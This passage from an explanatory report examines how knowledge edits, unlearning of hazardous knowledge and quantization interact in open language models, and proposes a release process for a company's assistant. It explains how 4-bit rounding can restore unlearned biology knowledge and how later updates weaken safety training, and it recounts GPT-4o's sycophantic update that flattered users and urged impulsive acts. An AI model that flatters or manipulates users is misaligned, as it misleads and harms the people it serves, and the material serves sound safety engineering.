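| MEMIT and AWQ | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT and RMU | 0.01 | 0.03 | not tested |

Edits and compression interact differently in each model, so a company can't assume that the best order for MEMIT and AWQ in a study of Llama also holds for Mistral. RMU combined best with other methods, and pairs that included it were more consistent, with a sensitivity of at most 0.04 on every test. But RMU was also the only method that the researchers failed to transfer, as they found no settings that made it work on Yi.

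The better order was mostly the same for Llama-3 8B Instruct as for the base model. Pruning before editing raised the Instruct model's edit success from 94% to 99%, and unlearning before pruning lowered its WMDP score from 32% to 27%. The better order differed with MEMIT and RMU, where editing first was better by four points on the Instruct model and unlearning first was better by one point on the base model.

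On the smaller Llama-3.2 1B, edits made by fine-tuning scored 100% for edit success when Wanda was applied before editing and 90% when it was applied afterwards. Generalization to reworded questions was better when Wanda came after editing, at 75% compared with 65%. The researchers describe the trends as similar across model sizes, which is true of edit success but not of generalization.

### Limits of the experiments

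All the models had between 1 and 9 billion weights. Larger models lose less from the same compression, so their edits may survive better too, but the study has no evidence on this. The study covers only ten methods, a small sample of those in use, and omits AlphaEdit and negative preference optimization. It did not test refusals or toxic language. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the researchers did not combine pruning with quantization.

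WMDP is a multiple-choice test, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge that it measures unlearning imperfectly. When a combination looks composable on WMDP, the knowledge may still be in the model, hidden after both changes rather than removed.

An average can also hide losses. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J by only 3 points, but 18% of the edits that had worked stopped working. Most of this loss was offset by edits that had failed before and now worked. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report averages over batches, so two orders with the same score may preserve different facts. To find such losses, the company has to check each of its 50 answers.

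Fine-tuning tends to erase edited facts more readily than original ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports this even for a model that gave its edited answers a probability above 99% and the original facts only about 60%. A test run right after an edit, even if the model answers confidently, therefore gives little indication of how well the edit will survive the next update.

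### Later experiments with other kinds of update

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested other combinations. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens earlier edits and that edits also make later fine-tuning less effective. After fine-tuning on a new task, edited models scored on average 6% lower than unedited ones with LoRA and 15% lower with full fine-tuning, although the results varied widely among models.

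The closest successor to the work on composability is *Defenses at Odds*, by Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026). They studied six *defenses*, which are updates that make a model safer, more private or less biased. For safety they used direct preference optimization (DPO) and adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse even when a program alters its input. For privacy they used RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO) to remove the TOFU biographies. Two other methods reduced stereotypes. They applied pairs of defenses with different aims, in both orders, to six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, which gave 144 combinations.

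Their measure is the share of the earlier defense's gain that the later one reverses:

(risk after both − risk after the first) / (original risk − risk after the first)

A value of 0 means the earlier protection is intact, and 1 means it is gone. On Llama-3.2 1B, DPO reduced the success rate of harmful requests from about 65% to 46.7%. NPO then removed the biographies but raised the rate to 51.0%, undoing 4.3 of the about 18.6 points DPO had gained, a value of 0.23. When NPO followed adversarial training instead, the rate fell further, from 29.5% to 25.9%.

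In 57 of the 144 combinations, the later defense worked but weakened the earlier one. Some of these losses were tiny, such as one of 0.04% of the earlier gain, but 31 were more than a tenth of it. These conflicts were most common when the earlier defense reduced bias (30 of 48 combinations) and least common when it was unlearning (9 of 48). Adversarial training did the most damage, reversing between 19% and 72% of the reduction in bias in all 12 cases where it was applied second.

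The order of updates mattered here too. On Llama-3.2 1B, applying RMU after DPO reversed 31% of DPO's safety gain, but when RMU came first, DPO slightly strengthened the unlearning. MMLU was again little help in detecting conflicts, since most models stayed close to their starting score. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller conflicts could show up as improvements if the experiments were repeated.

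They examined 11 of the combinations to look for a cause. They found the direction in which the first defense had moved the model's activations and checked whether the second moved them back. It did in all eight cases where protection had weakened and in none of the other three. However, the size of the reversal did not reliably indicate the amount of damage. The case with the largest loss, 70% of the safety gain, had one of the smallest reversals.

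Their remedy adds a penalty to the second defense's training whenever that training pushes activations back in this way. In six conflicts, the penalty prevented nearly all of the loss while the second defense kept at least 97% of its own gain. To use the penalty, a developer must keep examples of the earlier problem and copies of the model from before and after the first defense. The six conflicts were among the 11 cases that led to the remedy, so it still needs testing on new combinations.

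A model's earlier training can also affect how an update turns out. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers put copies of a model through the same four stages of fine-tuning in four different orders, then applied an identical unlearning procedure to each copy. The copies diverged unpredictably within a few steps, even those that had started with similar scores. A company that downloads an open model rarely knows the order of its earlier training, so it can't count on a published sequence of updates to work the same way on its copy.

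## Why quantization can undo unlearning

Suppose the company unlearns hazardous biology in its 16-bit model, then makes a 4-bit version by rounding every weight to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning lowered a weight from 0.37 to 0.36, the change disappears, because both values round to 0.4. If unlearning lowered it to 0.34, the change grows, because 0.34 rounds to 0.3. The values that round to the same number form a *bin*. The bin for 0.4 runs from 0.35 to 0.45, and a change survives only if it moves the weight into another bin. If too few weights change bins, the 4-bit model may behave like the original and bring back the hazardous knowledge.

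### How much knowledge comes back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. They then rounded each weight to the nearest point on an 8-bit or 4-bit grid. The table shows how closely each model reproduced the text targeted for unlearning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

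| Model | News, 16 bits | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Books, 16 bits | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | not tested | 18.5 | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
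| NPO with training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits hardly changed the unlearned models, but at 4 bits most of them reproduced nearly as much memorized text as the original model did at the same precision. Across the protected methods, 4-bit rounding raised the share of targeted knowledge that the models retained from an average of 21% to 83%. GPTQ and AWQ preserved the unlearning only slightly better than simple rounding. With NPO and retain-set training, the news score was 33.2 after simple rounding, 30.1 after GPTQ and 29.4 after AWQ.

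The two percentages have different baselines. On the books, Zhang and colleagues give 13% before rounding and 89% after it for gradient ascent with a penalty. The 13% is 13.0 divided by the original model's 99.8, but the 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the original model's score at 4 bits. After rounding, the unlearned model's recitation score is 76% of the 16-bit original's on the books and 58% on the news. The 4-bit original is the right comparison for judging whether unlearning still has any effect, while the 16-bit original is better for judging how much text a user could get back.

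### The small-update explanation

The *learning rate* determines how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues unlearned at a rate of 10⁻⁵, while Meta pretrained Llama-3 8B at a peak rate 30 times higher, 3 × 10⁻⁴. Developers choose low rates for unlearning to protect the model's general ability, and the retain-set term further limits how far the weights move. The unlearned weights therefore stay close to the original ones, and most of them round to the same values as the originals. A 4-bit grid is about 16 times coarser than an 8-bit grid, which would explain why 8-bit quantization undid much less of the unlearning.

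If this account is right, rounding should undo the damage from unlearning as well as the forgetting, and it did. Gradient ascent with retain-set training had cut the model's score on retained news articles from 55.2 to 34.2. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 47.7, almost the same as the original model's 48.2 at 4 bits. RMU had left a model trained on the books with a score of 0 on retained material. Rounding to 4 bits raised that score to 41.8, and recitation of the forgotten books rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Random errors would be unlikely to repair a model, so rounding probably cancelled much of the update in these runs.

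Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, put numbers on the explanation. They start from a limit on the typical change per weight:

|change| ≤ √(2ε / (n × F))

Here ε is the rise in retain-set loss that the developer will accept, n is the number of weights that change, and F is the average sensitivity of that loss to a weight. For Llama-3.1-8B they set ε to 0.02 and F to about 1. If all 8.03 billion weights change, the limit is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per weight. They compare this with a bin width of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ in NF4, a common 4-bit format, which is about 380 times larger. (Their appendix shows that the narrowest gap between NF4 values is really about 1.2 × 10⁻³, and that 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ is 70% of it.)

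The limit depends heavily on F, and a value of 1 is hard to believe. MANSU, Sadhu and colleagues' unlearning method, changes about 3.2% of the weights by at least 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ each. With F = 1, the same formula gives a rise of about 90 in the retain-set loss, enough to destroy the model, but the model's MMLU score fell by only 3 points. MANSU avoids the most sensitive weights, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, F is probably far below 1, and a diffuse update could then be much larger than 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ without harm. When Sadhu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on all weights, the typical change was only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but a low learning rate and a short run could explain that even if there were no such limit.

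Their results also show much less recovery than the explanation suggests. On WMDP's biology questions, gradient ascent lowered the model's score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and rounding to NF4 raised it to 31.0%. If rounding had erased the update, the score would have returned to about 76%. With NPO, the score fell slightly after rounding, from 44.3% to 42.3%. On a few hundred questions, chance alone can move a score by two or three points, so several of the paper's differences may be due to chance. The largest difference in its main results was 13 points, for Qwen-3-8B on the cybersecurity questions.

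### Whether small updates round to zero

An update smaller than the rounding step can still change a weight's rounded value. Sadhu and colleagues write that changes smaller than a bin round to zero, and *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) states that any update smaller than the rounding step disappears, but neither claim holds for every individual weight. With a step of 0.1, lowering a weight from 0.36 to 0.34 is a change of a fifth of a step, but the rounded weight moves from 0.4 to 0.3.

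The following estimate does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that weights are spread evenly within their bins and that unlearning moves each one by 1/380 of a bin. Only about 1 weight in 380 starts close enough to an edge to cross it. After rounding, that weight has moved a whole bin, which is 380 times the intended change, and the other 379 have not moved. The average change is therefore the same after rounding as before.

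The change becomes noisier, though. A unit with 4,096 inputs has about 11 jumps, give or take about 3 by chance. If the inputs are similar in size and all the changes push the unit's output the same way, the total shift is right to within about 30%. If some changes cancel others, the noise is larger relative to the total shift.

Rounding also adds an error to each weight, typically 0.29 of a bin. Over 4,096 inputs with random signs, these errors add up to about 18 bins, compared with 11 for the unlearning. So rounding may disturb each unit more than unlearning did, even when it preserves the average effect of unlearning.

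Rounding can also erase small weight changes in ordinary 16-bit models. Sadhu and colleagues measured forgetting in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values near 0.009 (the average size of the weights they measured) are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart. A change of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ is 28 times smaller than that gap, but the BF16 model's score still fell by 50 points, so rounding cannot simply have erased such changes.

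Mishra and Mehreen measured how much the weights of a 7-billion-weight model changed after gradient ascent with retain-set training. About 83% of the weights did not change, and the average change over all weights was 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the other 17% moved by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on average. They report that more than 99.9% of the weights stayed in the same bin at 4 bits, but their calculation used a bin width of about 0.27. Bins that wide would put almost all of a language model's weights into one or two bins and make the model useless. With the narrowest NF4 gap of 1.2 × 10⁻³, an average change of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would move about 1 weight in 40 into a different bin.

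The MUSE experiment also shows that a low learning rate alone is not enough to make an update vanish. The original models memorized the text through fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning, and that memory partly survived rounding to 4 bits. On the books, the original model scored 85.5 points more than the retrained one before rounding and 71.7 points more after it. On the news, the difference fell from 37.6 to 15.7 points. Unlearning may change the weights less than memorization did because of its retain-set term, and the number of training steps may also differ.

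Another possible explanation is that unlearning is often fragile, so rounding errors disrupt it, while memorization is more robust. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) offers some support. It compares ways of training a model to forget, including *zeroth-order* optimization, which tries random changes to the weights and compares the resulting losses instead of calculating a gradient. After quantization, models unlearned this way revealed much less of the forgotten text than the others. The paper hypothesizes that random trials lead to a different region of possible weights, where forgetting is more stable. An experiment like Kaya's, which replaces the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size, could separate the two explanations. If random errors brought back as much knowledge as real ones do, the cause would be fragility rather than the loss of small changes.

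### Larger updates in fewer places

One remedy is to make larger changes, so that more weights round to different values, but raising the learning rate for the whole model does too much damage. When Zhang and colleagues raised it to 10⁻⁴, two of the four models made to unlearn the books scored 0 on retained material, and a third scored 1.6.

SURE applies the higher learning rate to only part of the model. It measures how strongly the forgetting loss responds to each module, such as an attention head or a feed-forward part, and trains only the 1–10% of modules with the strongest response. On the books, NPO with retain-set training scored 66.0 for recitation at 4 bits without SURE and 0 with it. On the news, SURE lowered the score from 33.2 to 21.1, close to the retrained model's 18.5.

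How much SURE harms the model's other abilities depends on the unlearning method. In 4-bit models unlearned with NPO, SURE lowered the score on retained book material from 53.2 to 43.2 with retain-set training, and from 50.4 to 34.9 with a penalty instead. When SURE was added to gradient ascent with retain-set training, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization. Zhang and colleagues found SURE very sensitive to its settings.

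Ranjan and colleagues choose whole layers instead, and add a term that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, their full method scored 12.4 for memorization at full precision, 20.4 at 8 bits and 24.4 at 4 bits. SURE with NPO scored higher at full precision (16.0) but nearly the same at 8 bits (20.6) and 4 bits (24.2). Unlike in the MUSE experiments, most of the increase came at 8 bits, so a company can't assume that 8-bit quantization always preserves unlearning.

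To show why larger updates should last through quantization, Ranjan and colleagues counted the weights that changed by at least half a rounding step. The share was 5.6% with their method, 2.8% with SURE and 0.7% with gradient ascent on the full model. These shares don't measure how many weights round to a new value, because a weight can change by more than half a step and still round to the same one. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.36 and 0.44 both round to 0.4. They also report that the median change with their method was 1.18 times half a step. That would put more than half of the weights above the threshold, rather than 5.6%, so the two figures can't describe the same set of weights.

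### Unlearning with LoRA

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) unlearn with LoRA, which tolerates learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more. LoRA also has a setting that multiplies the size of the whole update. They add LoRA's matrices to the original weights before quantization, so the rounding applies to the combined values. An operator could instead keep the matrices separate at 16 bits to avoid rounding them, but anyone with the open weights could then remove the matrices and recover the old knowledge.

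The table shows the method's results on the MUSE benchmark for Llama-2-7B quantized to 4 bits. Lower scores are better for recitation, and higher scores are better for retained knowledge.

| Method and text | Recitation, full fine-tuning | Recitation, LoRA | Retained knowledge, full fine-tuning | Retained knowledge, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with penalty, books | 0.0 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
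| NPO with training, books | 41.2 | 20.3 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| NPO with penalty, books | 38.7 | 17.0 | 48.5 | 42.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training, news | 42.1 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO with training, news | 23.9 | 37.8 | 44.0 | 46.4 |

LoRA often preserved more general knowledge at 4 bits, and it often improved forgetting of the books. In the first row of the table, it also lowered the score on questions about the forgotten books from 23.6 to 0. For the news, however, NPO with retain-set training produced much less forgetting with LoRA than without it.

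The fully fine-tuned models in these experiments hardly recovered anything either, so the results don't show that LoRA prevents recovery. With NPO and retain-set training, the recitation score on the books was 54.6 before rounding and 41.2 after it. With gradient ascent and retain-set training, the score was 0 both times, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model, unlearned by the same method, rose from 0 to 17.9. Abitante and colleagues nevertheless describe their full fine-tuning results as a failure caused by quantization. LoRA may unlearn some texts better, but its advantage here has little to do with moving weights across bin edges.

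### A minimum size for each change

MANSU is designed to guarantee that every weight change survives quantization. Sadhu and colleagues identify the feed-forward layers that contribute most to correct answers on the forget set and train only those layers. During training, they penalize changes to the model's predictions on harmless questions and don't change the weights that matter most for those questions. Afterwards, they increase any weight change smaller than 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ to that size, keeping its direction.

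On Llama-3.1-8B, MANSU reduced the WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and rounding then lowered it to 39.0%. MMLU fell from 60.3% to 57.3%. NPO, which sets no minimum, ended at 42.3% on biology and 56.3% on MMLU, so MANSU's advantage was small, and neither method brought the biology score close to chance. Qwen-3-8B still scored 58.1% on biology after MANSU and rounding, down from 80.3% originally.

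The guarantee covers only weights in the narrow bins near zero. NF4 has 16 unevenly spaced values, close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, and a weight is certain to leave its bin only if it changes by at least the bin's width. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. By their count, the proof covers about 65% of the weights in the chosen layers, and they rely on experiments for the rest.

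Even that share looks too high, because they also report that the average weight is 0.60 times the largest value on its grid. If 65% of the weights were below 0.08 on that scale, the average could be at most about 0.40, even with all the others at the maximum. An average of 0.60 allows at most 43% of the weights to be below 0.08.

The published minimum doesn't guarantee that a weight will change bins, even where bins are narrow, because it is only 70% of the smallest gap. If weights lie evenly within their bins, a change of that minimum size (8.4 × 10⁻⁴) moves a weight into a new bin about 70% of the time in the narrowest bin and about 24% of the time in one of the widest (about 3.6 × 10⁻³ across). Raising the minimum to the width of the widest bin would cover every weight, but it would more than quadruple the smallest changes and could harm other knowledge.

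The paper is also inconsistent about what happens to small changes. In the main text they are enlarged to the minimum, but in an appendix they are reset to zero, which would produce a different model. The minimum also wasn't needed to prevent recovery, since the biology score without it was 51.3% before rounding and about 50.5% after. With the minimum, forgetting was better and the MMLU score was higher, though a higher MMLU score is odd for a step that is supposed to enlarge the changes.

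### Why unlearning first can still be better

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that unlearning before compression usually removed more hazardous knowledge than the opposite order. This is compatible with the recovery on MUSE, because Zhang and colleagues only compared an unlearned model before and after quantization and did not try quantizing first. Unlearning first can lose much of its effect to rounding and still work better than quantizing first.

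When Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed a model before unlearning, they compressed it again afterward. Unlearning then starts from weights already on the grid, so, as with edits, the second rounding cancels any change smaller than half a step if the grid stays the same. The claim that small updates round to zero fits this order much better than unlearning first. This cancellation would explain why RMU left much more hazardous knowledge when GPTQ came first. AWQ showed no such difference, perhaps because it rescales the weights before each rounding, so the grid may shift.

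When unlearning is done before quantization, the amount of recovery also varies with the method and the test. The table gives WMDP scores in percent and the other scores on a scale from 0 to 100. RWKU is a test of how well a model has unlearned facts about famous people.

| Study | Test | Method | Original | Unlearned | Then 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MUSE books, recitation | NPO with training | 99.8 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
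| Abitante and colleagues | MUSE books, recitation | NPO with training | 99.7 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MUSE books, recitation | RMU | 99.8 | 14.2 | 50.5 |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | WMDP | RMU, then GPTQ | 58 | 29 | 27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RWKU, questions | Gradient ascent | 76.4 | 27.6 | 49.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RWKU, questions | NPO | 76.4 | 36.1 | 42.7 |
| Sadhu and colleagues | WMDP biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 |

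The models recovered most at reciting texts they had recently memorized and least on WMDP. WMDP's multiple-choice score may miss some recovery, since a model can regain the ability to write about a subject without choosing more right answers. The two RMU results also come from very different models. The model unlearned on the books had lost all the knowledge it was supposed to keep before rounding, while the model tested on WMDP had kept most of its general ability.

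Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement, that Kolbeinsson and colleagues overlooked the preservation of general ability. This is unconvincing because both RMU and gradient difference include a term that protects performance on the retain set. A stronger, related objection is that the models had also lost much of their general ability after gradient difference and 4-bit quantization, so their low WMDP scores may reflect general damage as much as lasting removal.

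Quantization doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing a model's internal representations, reports no consistent return of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept recitation low on both MUSE datasets after 4-bit quantization.

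The company should therefore unlearn on the 16-bit weights and quantize once. If it has to unlearn more, it should start again from the 16-bit copy. It should compare the result with a 4-bit version of the original model, because rounding alone lowers scores, which can look like forgetting. WMDP should not be the only test. If the company also has to remove song lyrics, it should give the 4-bit model the opening lines and ask it to continue.

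## Managing several updates in a live service

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release. The update had made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

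### The GPT-4o rollback

For each such update, OpenAI's engineers test many small post-training adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and test that. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Post-training uses several *reward signals* to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

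An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A change that lowers this share by 10 points, to 70%, still leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69. Two such changes would each pass a test alone, but together they lower the share to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

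OpenAI's tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release, completing it on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

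Testing the combined model was therefore necessary but not enough, because nobody had a test for the property that failed. There is also limited evidence that the combination caused the fault. OpenAI writes only that each change "may have played a part", and its account gives no results for versions with one change left out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, attributed the fault to giving short-term feedback too much weight. If that alone was enough to cause it, the other changes mattered less. All of the changes concerned post-training, so the case provides no evidence about edits, unlearning or compression.

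OpenAI promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when its measurements looked good. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

An unwanted habit can also spread through several versions before anyone looks for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal accidentally favored metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the faulty signal. Its coding tool also had a written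 instruction, repeated twice, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant (quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*).

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

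| Change | Active | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the assistant became forgetful |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one test |

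The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks and affected different users, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the faults. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause.

The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the damage when it removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of each one. This method, called *ablation*, also works for weight changes. With five updates, an engineer builds five versions, each omitting a different update, and checks which version no longer has the fault. The method fails if two updates each cause the fault independently, because the fault remains when either one is removed.

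Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the assistant less capable.

### How many combinations to test

Five updates form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs and can be applied in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. A sixth update raises these counts to 15 pairs and 720 orders. Building one version for each of the 120 orders takes 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 update runs, even if engineers save and reuse every intermediate model. Checking all five updates on each finished version takes 600 tests.

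A company that commits to one order needs far fewer tests. After applying each update, it tests that update and all the earlier ones. Five updates therefore take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 tests, plus a test of general ability at each step. However, the company may miss a better order.

Practical limits also rule out many orders. If compression has to come last, only 24 orders of the five updates remain. If three of the five are lists of factual corrections, an engineer can merge them into one batch, which leaves three updates and six possible orders. Corrections to the same subject can still conflict within the batch.

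The company can skip the ten pair tests if the final model passes every test, since no customer will use a model with only two of the updates. Pair tests can't replace a test of the final model, but they help engineers find the cause when that model fails. Skipping them is a disadvantage if the company later withdraws one update, because the remaining four form a combination that nobody has tested.

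It is riskier to leave an order of updates untested because a published study found that order made no difference. Order made no difference for MEMIT edits and AWQ compression on Llama-3 8B, but it did on Mistral 7B. Shorter tests of general ability are reasonable between steps, as long as the final model gets the full test. With 300 questions, chance can move a score of 60% by about 5.5 points either way, so a short test will detect a collapse but not a small decline. The 50 corrections take little time to check, so they should stay in every round of testing.

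### A schedule for the customer assistant

Experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues on pairs of updates suggest that the company should unlearn first, compress second and edit last. Unlearning usually worked better before compression, and most edits worked better after pruning or AWQ. With GPTQ, edits worked better before compression, so the order becomes unlearning, editing, then compression.

Editing a model after compression is awkward because an engineer usually has to expand the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, edit them and compress them again. The expansion doesn't recover the detail lost in the first compression, and the second compression also affects the edits.

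This extra work has no clear benefit for MEMIT, whose edits on Llama-3 8B did at least as well when made before AWQ or GPTQ compression as after it. The company can therefore finish both weight changes at 16 bits and compress once. For fine-tuning and LoRA, applying AWQ before editing raised edit success by 0.04 to 0.09, which may justify the second rounding if the company uses either method for its corrections.

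The three-way experiments, which used pruning, do not confirm the order derived from pairs. Unlearning, then pruning, then editing gave the lowest edit success of all six orders on the base model and the second lowest on the chat model, and the lowest MMLU score on both. The experiments also do not clearly support unlearning, then editing, then compressing, which kept the fewest edits on the chat model. Editing before unlearning kept more edits, although the chat model scored about the same on reworded questions either way (80% and 81%). The order that Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend, which starts with compression, removed less of the hazardous knowledge than most orders did.

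No order is therefore safe to adopt without a test. These are reasonable candidates:

| Steps, starting from the 16-bit original | Reason to try it |
|---|---|
| RMU, MEMIT, then AWQ or GPTQ | Fits most of the pair results for MEMIT and needs one rounding |
| MEMIT, RMU, then AWQ or GPTQ | Kept more edits in the three-way tests and needs one rounding |
| RMU, AWQ, MEMIT, then AWQ again | Follows the general pattern in the pair results |

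The table gives five versions to test, including two from each of the first two rows. Testing each on the corrections, hazardous knowledge, refusals and general ability takes 20 tests. Covering all six orders with both compression methods would require 12 versions and 48 tests. The second row requires unlearning with RMU, because gradient ascent and gradient difference destroyed many earlier edits.

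If AWQ and GPTQ both weaken the model's refusals, the company can try a 4-bit GGUF file, which caused little or no overall change in refusals in two audits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test GGUF, so the company would have to test whether edits and unlearning survive in that format. The company should do any fine-tuning of its own before all of these steps, since fine-tuning can erase edits and weaken refusals.

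### Checks that experiments support

After each new update, the company should repeat the tests for every earlier one. Otherwise it could miss a failure like the one in the pair experiments, where LoRA edits brought back hazardous knowledge that gradient difference had removed. Engineers should also compare results for each of the 50 corrections, not just the average.

The final tests have to use the exact compressed file that customers will receive, running in the same software. Rounding can undo earlier updates, and its effects differ even between versions made with the same named method, so testing the 16-bit model or someone else's 4-bit version cannot replace these tests.

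Experiments also support rebuilding the model rather than adding one change on top of another. Long sequences of edits ruined a model that tolerated one large batch, and repeated unlearning kept eroding other knowledge. For each planned release, the company should therefore return to the original 16-bit weights, apply all the corrections in one batch, unlearn all the unwanted material together and then compress the model once. Because this produces new weights, the company has to repeat every test.

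### Release rules that rest on judgement

The advice below comes from ordinary engineering practice and the two developers' accounts. None of the experiments tested how to keep records, release a model in stages or decide when to rebuild.

The company should keep an untouched copy of the original weights and a log of every update. The log should record the order of the updates and, for each one, the data, all settings, software versions, random seeds and test results, so that an engineer can rebuild the same model. Storage costs comparatively little. The original takes 16 gigabytes and each 4-bit release about 4.5, so the original and 20 releases need about 106 gigabytes.

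The operator should set limits on how far scores may fall before it sees the results, and compare each release with the original model as well as with the previous version. If it compares only with the previous version and allows a loss of 2 points per update, five updates that each lower a score by 1.5 points will all pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points.

Small urgent corrections can go on top of the current 16-bit version between planned releases. A sensible starting point is to rebuild after five corrections, or sooner if an earlier update fails its test or general ability falls 2 points below that of the original model in the same format. If a rebuilt model has the same fault, the cause probably lies in the original model or in one of the updates, and another rebuild won't help.

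A staged release limits how many customers encounter a fault that the tests missed. If a service handles 20,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Someone still has to recognize the fault when it appears. Approval ratings alone would not have exposed the problem with GPT-4o's update, because the users who tried it before release liked it.

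The previous release should stay ready to run, and a change to the system prompt can limit the harm while engineers switch back. A rollback also undoes repairs, so returning to a version from before the unlearning restores the hazardous knowledge. The log should therefore mark versions that nobody may redeploy.

### Permanent changes and removable ones

A learned prefix or a LoRA adapter is easier to remove than a permanent weight change, but it usually slows the model down. Arif and colleagues compared three removable patches meant to reduce toxic language in LLaMA-2 7B. The *rank* of an adapter is the number of columns in its first thin matrix. The file sizes below assume 16 bits per number.

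| Patch | Numbers added | File size | Extra running time | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 0.4 MB | 2.5% | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 22.5% | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 80 MB | 24% | 73% |

Making the adapter 16 times smaller barely reduced running time, so most of the delay probably comes from having extra matrices in many layers, whatever their size. Adding the matrices permanently to the weights removes the delay, but the operator then needs a saved copy to reverse the change.

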